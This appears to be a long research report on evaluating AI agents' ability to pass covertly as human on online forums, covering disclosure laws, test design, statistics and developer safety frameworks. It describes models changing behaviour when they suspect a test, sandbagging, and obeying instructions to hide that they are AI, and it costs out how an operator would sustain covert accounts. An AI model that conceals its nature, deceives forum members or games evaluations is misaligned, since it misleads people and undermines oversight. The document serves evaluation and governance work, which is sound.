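0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30% ≈ 3%

On a forum where it never suspected a test, the rate would be 30%.

The 2% and 30% are invented figures. A model may also suspect a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how common test awareness is but hardly estimates its effect. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. We can't tell from that figure whether the choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

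A test can also overstate bad behaviour, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may behave worse than it would towards people it believed were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating this behaviour as important evidence of a problem. That seems right, because a model that assumes on weak evidence that people aren't real could make the same mistake on a real forum.

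A model's ability to recognize tests can probably distort disclosure results too. A one-line character description followed by "Are you a human?" looks very much like a test, so a model may disclose that it is an AI more often there than it would in a long thread about an everyday topic. Capability tests have less of this problem because testers ask the model to do its best, although it could still underperform on purpose.

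### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *RealityTest*. Its main disclosure duty falls on providers, broadly the companies that develop an AI system and market it or put it into use under their own name. They must design any system meant to interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

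Article 50 doesn't specify how the system must tell people. A label in the chat window would probably be enough even if the model denied being AI when asked, so a low score on *RealityTest* doesn't by itself show a breach.

The United States has a patchwork of state laws. The table compares some of the main ones with Article 50.

| Law | Whom it binds | What they must disclose | Does it reach a covert agent on a forum? |
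|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | That the system is an AI, by the first interaction, unless obvious | Arguably, if the operator built the agent |
| California's bot law (2019) | Anyone who uses a bot to mislead people in California in order to sell something or influence a vote | That it is a bot | Only if it sells or campaigns |
| California's companion chatbot law (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | That the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person could think otherwise, with repeated reminders for minors | Rarely |
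| New York's AI companion law (2025) | Operators of AI companions | That the user is not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | Rarely |
| Utah's AI law (2024, amended 2025) | Businesses dealing with consumers, and some licensed professions | That the customer is dealing with an AI, if the customer clearly asks; professionals must volunteer it in high-risk conversations | Only if it sells |
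| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Businesses dealing with consumers | That the consumer is not dealing with a human, if the consumer could be misled | Only if it sells |

California's bot law comes closest to describing covert blending, but it has large gaps. An agent that secretly promotes a fertiliser for money could break it, but one that only gives advice about blight would not. The Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView would probably not have broken it either, because they weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election. They also may not have counted as bots, since the law defines a bot as an account where substantially all of the posts are not the result of a person, and a researcher had approved every Zurich comment.

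Utah's general rule is weak in a different way because it depends on customers clearly asking whether they are talking to an AI. In *RealityTest*, fewer than a third of the responses contained a clear question of this kind, even though the task was to find out.

Article 50 also places some duties on deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. When they publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A covert operator who posts unreviewed political commentary might fall under this rule, but someone who runs an agent purely as a hobby is not a deployer.

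### What developers' own rules require

Developers' usage policies cover more purposes than most of these laws. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to use Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human when they aren't. Google's policy forbids passing off generated content as solely human work to deceive people. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid presenting the models' output as human-generated. A covert agent that only chats about tomatoes could therefore break its developer's rules without breaking any of the American laws in the table.

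The usual penalty is losing access to the model. Anthropic and Google can impose it when they notice the misuse, but Meta can't cut off someone who runs Llama privately.

Some developers also publish rules for the model itself. Under Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses in training, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even while playing a character. Opus 4.6's disclosure rate of under 5% when its instructions forbade disclosure seems to conflict with this rule. Evasive replies may account for part of the gap, because *RealityTest* counts them as non-disclosure even though they aren't outright denials. But Wynne also found that all eight models followed instructions to hide that they were AI.

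### Do the rules bind only the honest?

Someone who sets up a network of fake accounts posing as Americans has already decided to deceive people, and is unlikely to label the accounts as AI just because a law requires it. On this view, disclosure rules mostly lead to labels on accounts that weren't trying to deceive anyone.

Disclosure rules could even help the AI accounts that don't disclose. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them AI, and 60 of those start to say they are AI. The AI share of the unlabelled accounts falls from 10% to about 4%. Readers would be right to trust unlabelled accounts slightly more, and the 40 undisclosed AI accounts would benefit from that trust.

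Gausen and colleagues concede that disclosure on request can't help people who never think to ask. They reply that it still burdens deceivers, who must either risk the question or work to suppress the honest answer. Suppressing it currently takes a one-sentence instruction, so the reply would be much stronger if models disclosed that they are AI even when the operator told them not to. The researchers suggest training models to resist instructions to conceal, or adding a filter that recognises questions about identity, and note that developers already use such techniques for other safety purposes. Neither would stop an operator who can retrain an open-weight model or remove its filter.

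A stronger argument for disclosure rules is that they create liability. Suppose a regulator discovers that a company runs forty AI accounts that pose as gardeners. If the law requires disclosure, the company's failure to disclose can be enough to establish a violation. Otherwise, the regulator might have to prove that the posts were false or that someone lost money. Liability matters to businesses with a reputation and assets to lose, including the brands that buy old Reddit accounts, but far less to a foreign intelligence service.

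Design requirements also apply to the companies that sell chat agents, which are easier to find than their customers. A firm that sells ready-made agents in the EU has to build disclosure into them, so a customer who wants a covert agent must remove it or get an agent elsewhere. A company that names its support bot Jane without thinking about disclosure will disclose by default.

Honest operators may also account for most of the confusion that people notice. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 people in the UK, and 62.6% said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 90% of the experiences they described involved customer service or similar commercial settings, where disclosure rules have the most force. But people can't report agents they never suspected, and the rules are least likely to reach those agents.

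## How to build an evaluation of covert blending

To measure covert blending properly, researchers need to know from the start which accounts are AI, because surveys miss agents that nobody suspects and threat reports miss those that nobody catches. They can do this by placing agents in a community themselves and recording what other members think of them. This would be a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Nobody seems to have published a test with all the features below, but most of them appear separately in existing studies, and most of the statistical methods can be taken from medical trials.

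### The threat and the observer

To be testable, the question "Can this model pass as human online?" must specify what an operator wants, who might notice the agents and how long the agents must go undetected. For example, an operator might want a dozen agents to become accepted members of a hobby forum within six weeks so that they can later recommend products. A test for romance scams would need long private conversations, and a test for campaigns that fake public support would need many accounts in the same thread.

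The observers should be the people who would have to notice the agents in real life, here the forum's members and volunteer moderators. Researchers can also test software on the forum's logs, but they should report those results separately, because an average could hide a large difference between software and people. In the mixed teams that Yan and colleagues studied, a computer model identified the one AI in 95% of teams, while the human members did little better than guess.

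### Six weeks on a test forum

The forum should be closed to the public and cover a subject that gives people a reason to come back, such as gardening during the growing season. Di Maio and colleagues kept their group chats to three minutes partly because longer ones would have been hard to sustain without a topic. They suggest that future tests use themed rooms where people can post at any time.

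Participants agree to join a study of online communities. In the consent form, the researchers tell them that AI accounts may appear, but not when or how many. The researchers choose the agents' arrival dates at random and leave some copies of the forum without any agents, so members can't work out from the date when to be suspicious.

People who have read such a form are still more alert than ordinary forum members, so the test will probably overstate how often agents get caught. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by revealing the AI teammates only afterwards, with an ethics committee's approval, and Wellyanto and colleagues got approval to do the same. But concealment is easier to justify for one session than for six weeks, during which someone might confide in an agent or befriend it. A short study with full concealment, run alongside the main one, could estimate how much difference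 the warning makes.

New members attract some suspicion whether they are agents or humans. The control group should therefore consist of human newcomers who join on the same days as the agents, through the same sign-up page, and post about as often. If the agents were compared with established members instead, it would be unclear whether they drew more suspicion because they were new or because they seemed like machines.

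The researchers ask the newcomers to write their own posts, but some will paste in a chatbot's answers anyway. Medical trials have a similar problem with patients who don't follow their treatment. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes the option of analysing the results twice, once with everybody and once with only those who followed the protocol. The second analysis needs some caution, because people who follow instructions may differ in other ways from those who don't.

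Inattentive members could also make agents and newcomers look alike. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". It recommends adding a third group on placebo as the best check scientifically, although withholding an effective treatment is often unethical.

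On a forum, a deliberately weak chatbot can serve the same purpose without depriving anyone of treatment, as ELIZA did in the Turing tests by Jones and Bergen. If members accuse the weak chatbot no more often than they accuse newcomers, the other results mean little. An obvious bot may make everyone more suspicious, so it should run in separate copies of the forum. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) describes a gentler check, which gave a written hint to half of the 50 people judging medical dialogues. Better scores with the hint would show that the task could pick up subtle differences.

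The moderators are among the observers, so they must not know which accounts are agents. The analysts shouldn't know either. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) notes that hiding the assignment from researchers, patients or analysts reduces bias. Analysts can work with groups labelled A and B until they have settled every borderline case, such as whether "you sound like a brochure" counts as an accusation.

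Someone outside both groups has to know which accounts are AI so they can stop a harmful conversation. In the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, a facilitator watched every chat and could halt the game if the AI revealed private information. A forum monitor can similarly delete posts and suspend agents, but shouldn't approve posts in advance, because the test would then measure a person using a writing tool. This was one of the weaknesses of the Zurich experiment.

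The test runs for six weeks because some mistakes only become visible with time, such as a member giving incompatible accounts of their childhood or never being ill or on holiday. Researchers will be tempted to check the results early and stop once they seem clear, but checking five times, each with the usual 5% significance test, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. Saaibi Meléndez and colleagues describe methods that compensate for this with stricter cut-offs and a larger sample.

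Members need a way to report suspected agents that doesn't constantly remind them to be suspicious. An ordinary report menu can list "may be automated" among several other reasons. At the end of the evaluation, members answer a questionnaire, first about whether anything about other members seemed odd, and then about each account in a list that mixes agents and human newcomers.

The study should end with a debrief. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told participants about charities and investment funds that didn't exist, then debriefed them with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. A forum study should also let members withdraw their data, and should tell everyone which of the accused newcomers were people.

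### Four places to test

A closed forum is only one of the possible settings. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Setting | Realism | Cost | Consent | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests of single skills, such as keeping a life story consistent | Low | Low | Rarely an issue | Low |
| Simulated community in which models play the other members | Low to moderate | Low | Not needed | Low |
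| Closed platform with real people | Fairly high | High | Obtainable in advance | Moderate: members may grow attached to agents or follow bad advice |
| Open field trial on a public forum | Highest | Moderate | Very hard to obtain without alerting people | High: the agents deceive people who never agreed to take part |

Component tests, such as the identity tasks in RepliBench, are a quick first step. An agent that contradicts its own biography within a hundred posts probably doesn't need a six-week test. Passing every component test is weaker evidence than failing one, because an agent may have each skill and still use it at the wrong moment, for example by bringing up a member's divorce in a thread about compost.

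Simulated communities are good for finding software faults and comparing many versions of an agent. But they predict the final result poorly, because models don't behave like people even when playing the part of people. Akbulut and colleagues found that their chatbot used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation.

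The closed platform is the best setting for the main result. The Mastodon server at Notre Dame and the 305-account platform that La Gatta and colleagues used show that researchers can run one for several days. Running one for weeks mostly requires money and keeping people interested.

Only an open field trial tests people who aren't thinking about a study at all, but the dispute over the Zurich experiment shows why few ethics committees would approve another one like it. A platform could get closer to those conditions by inviting users once a year to opt in to unannounced tests, much as employees of some companies expect an occasional fake phishing email. It would show the agents' posts only to users who had opted in, most of whom would have forgotten doing so after eight months.

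### What to count

The main outcome is excess suspicion:

excess suspicion = detection rate for agents − false-accusation rate for human newcomers

In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, those rates were 31.7% and 27.6%, so excess suspicion was 4.1 percentage points.

Excess suspicion is easy to understand, but it depends partly on how suspicious readers are in general. The three hypothetical readers described earlier all had a d′ of 0.6, but excess suspicion was 24 points for the neutral reader and 14 for the trusting and suspicious ones. On a forum where nobody ever accuses anyone, excess suspicion is zero even for an unconvincing bot. Researchers should therefore also report d′ and both underlying rates.

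Time to first accusation shows how long agents last. Some accounts will leave before anyone accuses them, and counting those as successes would flatter the agents. A survival curve handles this by using only the accounts still present at the start of each week:

share still unaccused = product over all weeks so far of (1 − newly accused / accounts present at the start of the week)

The table gives an invented example with 50 agents.

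| Week | Present at start | Newly accused | Left without being accused | Share still unaccused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 45 | 9 | 6 | 72% |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 52% |

A simple count would give 28 of the 50 agents, or 56%, as having escaped accusation, while the survival curve gives 52%. Researchers should draw the same curve for the human newcomers, because 52% would be an excellent result for the agents if only half of the newcomers escaped accusation. Calendar time can mislead when accounts post at different rates, so a second curve should replace it with the number of each account's posts that members have read.

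Evaluators measure human help per account by recording how many minutes a person spent on each agent and what share of its posts that person changed or approved. Without this measure, an agent that runs alone for six weeks would get the same score as one that someone has to correct every evening.

Cost per surviving account combines the other outcomes into a figure close to what an operator cares about. Wellyanto and colleagues paid 3.9 cents each time their system called the model. At that price, an agent that posts four times a day for 30 days costs $4.68 in model calls. Suppose each account also needs 20 minutes from someone earning $30 an hour, which adds $10. If 52% of the accounts survive, each surviving account costs $14.68 / 0.52, or about $28. Most of that is human labour, so an agent that needed no help would cut the cost to $9 even if members caught it just as often.

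Persuasion needs its own score because an agent can change minds without passing as human. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in their finance and health studies that they were trying out an AI platform, and the chatbot still shifted some of the participants' choices. A combined score could give a disclosed, persuasive chatbot the same rating as a hidden one that convinces nobody. An agenda may also make an agent easier to spot. It makes sense to test agents without an agenda first, then give some of them a harmless one, such as praising rain barrels, to see whether excess suspicion rises.

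### How many accounts

The test has to establish that excess suspicion is smaller than some margin fixed in advance. Suppose the margin is 10 points, and members would in truth accuse 20% of newcomers and 20% of agents. Medical researchers have a standard formula for such cases, which *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives in a similar form:

accounts per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (margin − true difference)²

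Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accusation rates. The value of z₁ is 1.645 if the researchers accept a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the agents blend in. The value of z₂ is 0.842 if they want an 80% chance (the test's power) of reaching that conclusion when the two rates really are equal. The calculation is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.10² ≈ 198

so the test needs about 198 agents and 198 newcomers. Specialised software can give slightly larger numbers. In one example with a 5-point margin, *artbin*, a sample-size program for medical trials, asks for 457 people per group where the simple formula gives 446.

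The required number of accounts depends heavily on the assumptions. A 5-point margin would require about 792 per group. If agents really attracted 4 points more suspicion than newcomers, close to what Yan and colleagues observed, the 10-point margin would require about 590 per group instead of 198. Allowing only a 2.5% risk of a false conclusion, the European Medicines Agency's usual standard, would raise the original 198 to 252.

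The formula also treats every judgment as independent, but a suspicious member will accuse many accounts. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, call ignoring such clustering a particularly common error. The correction is to multiply by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgments per judge and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45 and each group needs about 288 accounts. About 58 members could judge all 576 accounts once. This correction is a cautious one if every member judges both agents and newcomers, because a member's general suspicion then raises both rates and partly cancels out of the difference.

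Similarity among the agents can be a bigger problem. If all 288 run on the same model and prompt, the test comes close to measuring one agent 288 times. If they share 12 personas, with 24 accounts each, and judgments of accounts with the same persona also have a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier for the agent group is 2.15. Radiologists have the same difficulty when they compare scanning methods, because both the doctors and the scans are samples. The *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* calculates how many of each a study needs.

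A forum with 288 agents would not be believable, so the researchers would have to spread them over many copies of the forum. With 24 copies, each could have 12 agents, 12 newcomers and perhaps 40 established members. Paying the 1,248 people $60 each would cost about $75,000, before staff costs. This is a lot for a university department but not for a large AI company. Google DeepMind's manipulation study, for example, had 10,101 participants.

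### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose a small test has 20 agents and 20 human newcomers, and members accuse eight of the agents and four of the humans. The 20-point difference isn't statistically significant, so a press release could truthfully report "no significant difference between AI and humans". But the 95% interval for excess suspicion runs from about −8 to 48 points, so the agents might blend in perfectly, or members might suspect them far more often than they suspect people.

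This mistake has been common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

The correct procedure is to calculate a confidence interval for excess suspicion and compare it with the 10-point margin. A 90% interval gives a 5% risk of error in one direction. The agents blend in to within the margin if the whole interval is below 10 points, and they don't if it is all above. An interval that contains 10 is inconclusive, as in the small test above.

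By this standard, the agents in the experiment by Yan and colleagues would pass if the margin were 10 points. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 90% interval for the agents' excess suspicion runs from about 0.3 to 7.9 points. The same data would be inconclusive with a 5-point margin, so researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results.

Axelsson suggests choosing a margin by asking how small a difference would still affect a decision. In covert blending, the operator makes that decision. If members accuse 30% of agents and 20% of newcomers, an operator with cheap accounts will hardly care, and might well tolerate an accusation rate of 60% for agents. A ten-point margin is therefore a demanding standard for blending in. Agents that miss it can still be useful to an operator who needs only a few to survive, which is another reason to report the cost per surviving agent.

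The margin is needed only on one side. If members accuse agents less often than they accuse people, as interrogators did with GPT-4.5, the agents have more than met the operator's goal.

Careless work can push the result in either direction. Axelsson and the European Medicines Agency both warn that sloppy trials make treatments look alike, and bored or distracted members would likewise make agents look more human than they are. Careless preparation of the agents makes them look less human, so a company that hopes to show its model is harmless could get that result by putting little effort into preparing them.

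### Getting the agent's best performance

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It can matter as much as the choice of model. In the five-minute Turing tests, a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Testers have to experiment with prompts because operators will.

Testers should include fine-tuned models and models without the usual training to be a helpful and polite assistant. When Pagan and colleagues compared models that imitated social media users, their classifier was least accurate at detecting text from versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus that had not had instruction training. In the same study, fine-tuning and descriptions of the user sometimes made the text easier to detect, so testers should try several configurations instead of assuming that the most complicated one is the strongest.

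A model's refusals can also hide its ability. If it declines to pose as a gardener, the test has measured its safeguards rather than its ability. Developers can test a "helpful-only" version, which has had less of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Outsiders usually can't get this version without the developer's cooperation, but they could test an open-weight model instead.

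The testers should choose the best configuration in a pilot study and leave it unchanged for the main test. If they tried ten configurations in the main test and reported the best, part of its lead would be luck. They should also publish how many configurations they tried and how much time and money they spent, because the result shows only what that effort achieved. An agent that members catch after the testers spend two days preparing it might go undetected after two months of preparation. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that the closed forum is a test, and even extensive work on the prompts might not prevent this.

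### Software in place of human judges

Paying over a thousand people for every new model is expensive, so developers will want to use automated judges. But a good substitute for people has to make the same mistakes they do. A judge that catches 90% of the agents is useful for moderating a forum, but it would give false reassurance in a test of whether ordinary members notice them.

In the framework of Mitropolsky and colleagues, whether one agent passes for another depends on who is judging. They show that results carry over from one comparison to another only under particular conditions. Fooling a model judge therefore doesn't show that an agent can fool a person, even if that judge can't tell two people apart.

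To validate an automated judge, researchers can give it the same accounts that members have judged and compare its detection rate, its false-accusation rate, the accounts it picks and its ranking of the agents with the members' results. Matching overall accuracy isn't enough, since a judge could reach the same percentage by accusing different accounts. Researchers should repeat the check with every new family of models and every new kind of community.

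Akbulut and colleagues set a good example in their manipulation study. They used an LLM to count manipulative techniques after checking it against 5,401 human annotations of chatbot messages. They didn't use the LLM judge for the finance and health studies because those checks covered only conversations about public policy. Similarly, a judge validated on a gardening forum would need another check before anyone used it on a dating site.

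### How results go out of date

A result describes one model and one group of observers at one time, and both change. People may learn to spot a particular style, or stop looking for it. Newcomers may also start to write more like the chatbots they use every day.

Running the same agent in every round would help to separate these changes. If members accused it 30% of the time in one year and 45% in the next, while the rate for newcomers stayed the same, the members would have improved. This agent should run on an open-weight model that the testers can store. The Gemini model that Wellyanto and colleagues used is no longer available, and they destroyed the processed messages at the end of the study to protect privacy, so nobody can repeat their experiment exactly.

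Evaluators should still compare each new generation of agents with a fresh group of human newcomers. Axelsson describes how a series of trials can gradually lower the standard when each new treatment only has to come close to the last one. Suppose the first generation of agents attracts as much suspicion as human newcomers, and each of the next two attracts 8 points more than the one before. Both would fall within a 10-point margin of their predecessors, but the third generation would attract 16 points more suspicion than the newcomers.

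### What to publish

Researchers should publish the evaluation's design, the outcomes with uncertainty intervals, and the amount of elicitation. This information lets others judge the result without making anyone better at deception. The best persona prompts, the fine-tuning data and a detailed account of which behaviour got agents caught are more useful to someone running covert agents. Researchers can share these privately with other evaluators, regulators and the platforms that need them for defence.

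Withholding material makes a result harder to check. Akbulut and colleagues published their protocols and study materials so that others could use the method, and Wellyanto and colleagues published their prompt template because little else of their system survived. Both decisions seem reasonable, since the first study tested manipulation with invented funds and the second used a ten-minute game. There is more reason to withhold a prompt that came from a long search for the agent that best avoids detection on a realistic forum. Members' posts also need protection, since six weeks of conversation can identify someone even without a name.

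### Existing tests

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, published in 2024 by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is an early template for this kind of evaluation. They tested the first Gemini models, which are now long out of date, on persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading to other computers and reasoning about themselves. In some of the persuasion tests, the model tried to get people to like it or click on a link. For some tasks the model couldn't finish alone, they estimated how much expert guidance it would have needed, which is a more refined version of counting human help. But the tests measured what the model could get people to do, not whether people took it for a human.

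The 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues sets out the methods behind the manipulation results in Google's Gemini 3 model card, the document that accompanies a model's release. A blending test should copy several of its features, including a control group, a large sample and separate scores for how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often it succeeded. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative techniques, it used them in 30.3% of its messages about public policy, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policy. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so the results of a blending test in one country may not apply in another.

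Anthropic has come closer to testing whole accounts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test of whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. According to the summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the model uses the tools of a simulated social media platform, where it has to cope with moderation and opposition. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage voting. Anthropic used a helpful-only model to measure ability rather than safeguards. It later tested Claude Sonnet 5 on "autonomous execution of influence operations" and reported the results as part of the model's safety against misuse.

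A simulated platform can show whether an agent can plan and sustain a campaign, but it can't show whether people would notice, because it has no human members. The table compares the main tests on the points that matter most for covert blending.

| Test | Observers | Did they know about the AI? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 paid participants | Yes | One chat of at least five exchanges |
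| *Agentic Influence Campaigns* | Simulated platform | No human observers | One simulated campaign |
| Yan and colleagues | 786 paid participants | Not until afterwards | One team task |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | 20 friends of the target | Not until afterwards | Up to ten minutes per game |
| Di Maio and colleagues | 17 people | They knew some members might be AI | Three minutes per room |

Yan and colleagues come closest to the design in this section, with undisclosed agents, a human comparison and a large enough sample, but they mainly fail to measure how the agents fare over time. The two tests from AI developers lack something more basic, human observers who could mistake the AI for a person. None of the five studies reports how long an account lasts among people, how much human help it needs or what each surviving account costs.

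## What results should trigger restrictions or monitoring

Suppose a developer runs the six-week test on its newest model, and forum members accuse the agents of being AI hardly more often than human newcomers are accused. The developer could release the model as planned, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. Some developers prepare for such choices by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they have agreed to act. Existing thresholds mostly concern weapons, hacking and automated AI research.

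A threshold for covert blending makes sense only if four claims are true:

1. Covert blending enables serious harm.
2. The new model adds to what operators can already do with other models.
3. The test measures the ability that matters.
4. Restricting the model reduces the harm.

### How serious the harm is

Schroeder and colleagues regard swarms of AI agents as a threat to democracy. A sceptic can reply that most of the campaigns discovered so far reached few people. The damage also tends to consist of many small harms, while developers' policies mostly guard against disasters.

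OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives as an example of severe harm more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If agents posing as romantic partners took $10,000 each from 100,000 people, the losses would also come to $1 billion, but from 100,000 incidents. The EU's AI Act has a broader idea of systemic risk. As the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) quotes it, the definition includes foreseeable harm to society as a whole that can spread at scale. (GPAI means general-purpose AI, and the code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the Act.)

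The case that agents passing as human can do serious harm seems strongest for fraud, reasonable for small communities and unproven for national elections. This favours starting with measures that take little effort, such as better record-keeping, and asking for stronger evidence before anyone withholds a model.

### What a new model adds

Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and with a persona prompt it was judged to be the human in 56% of its five-minute games in the 2025 Turing tests. Since at least 2025, then, operators have had a free model that people can't tell from a human in a short chat. If a regulator restricted every model that passes a Turing test, the rule would cover Llama and presumably every leading model released since, so it wouldn't distinguish among them. Holding back any one new model would still leave operators with Llama, which can't be recalled.

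Llama has also been used outside the laboratory. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, the Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView used it alongside GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The released comments don't show which model wrote each one, so we can't tell whether Llama did better or worse than the others.

This objection rules out a threshold based on short chats, but not one based on running an account for weeks without help, which is much harder and where models still have room to improve. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated influence campaigns, the model was more capable than earlier ones but still needed substantial human direction for most steps. It couldn't manage personas and networks of accounts effectively by itself.

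A useful threshold would therefore compare the new model with the best open-weight one on how long accounts last, how much human help they need and how much they cost. In the earlier cost example, suppose the agent that needs some human help, at $28 per surviving account, runs on the open-weight model, and the agent that needs none, at $9, runs on the new model. With $10,000, an operator could keep about 350 accounts going with the first agent and about 1,100 with the second, though the two might have identical win rates in a Turing test.

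How much the new model adds depends on the baseline. A person paid $30 an hour who spends five minutes on each of 120 posts costs $300 per account. The new model costs 97% less than that, but only about two thirds less than the open-weight agent.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline. Google defines its thresholds for misuse by the harm a model could add to a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it also considers what other public models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards.

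Comparing each new model only with the current best is sound for a single release, but it can miss a large change over a series of releases. If ten models in a row each cut the cost of a surviving account by 10%, the cost falls by 65% overall, although no developer has added much. One remedy is to also compare every new model with the same stored open-weight model.

Developers can also make the argument harder to use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' if it thinks industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office told developers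 to reserve such clauses for exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

For covert blending, the comparison with other models should count heavily in a decision to delay a release, since a delay achieves little if operators can get the same capability elsewhere. The comparison shouldn't decide whether to publish the result, because forum moderators need to know what agents can do, whichever company made them.

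### From a test score to less harm

Even a very good test forum can understate what agents can do, because its members are on alert and a determined operator may put more work into the agents than the testers did. OpenAI therefore treats the capabilities it elicits in one round of testing as a lower bound. The EU code requires developers to elicit capabilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and suggests that they document how the test differs from real conditions.

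The length of a forum test is a practical obstacle. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but a six-week test takes 30 before anyone analyses the results. Google's "alert thresholds" are lower limits meant to show that a model is approaching a capability threshold before the next full assessment. A developer could take a similar approach by running cheap component tests on early versions of a model, then running the forum test only if those set off an alert.

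Safeguards can affect a test score too. In simulated conversations where someone tried to run an influence operation, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. These figures measure how the released models respond to such requests, not how well they could pass as human. An operator could also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of an inappropriate response, twelve attempts would give a better than even chance of getting at least one, though that response might not help the operator much.

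Whether restricting an agent reduces harm depends mostly on what operators would use instead. In the example above, an operator who loses the $9 agent and switches to the $28 one can run about 350 accounts instead of 1,100. If the two agents cost the same, the restriction would barely affect the operator but would still affect harmless users such as language learners.

### What current frameworks cover

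OpenAI's and Google's frameworks and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contain no threshold that names impersonation or covert participation in human communities. The EU code doesn't name them either. The nearest category is harmful manipulation, but changing people's minds and passing as human are separate abilities.

#### OpenAI

The 2023 trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

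Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were split on the update as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion.

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework partly restores the subject by listing harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. However, it describes the approach as exploratory and sets no capability levels. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release and similar measures may address these risks better than tests before release.

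This fits poorly with the EU code, which OpenAI wrote the document partly to satisfy. The code's measures, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require measurable tiers for each of four named risks, including harmful manipulation, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so the version sent to the AI Office may contain the missing tiers. The company's position may also change. In August 2026 it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

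#### Google

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and the April 2026 version keeps it, marked "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company tracks this ability with new evaluations that include human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) connects its manipulation studies to the threshold.

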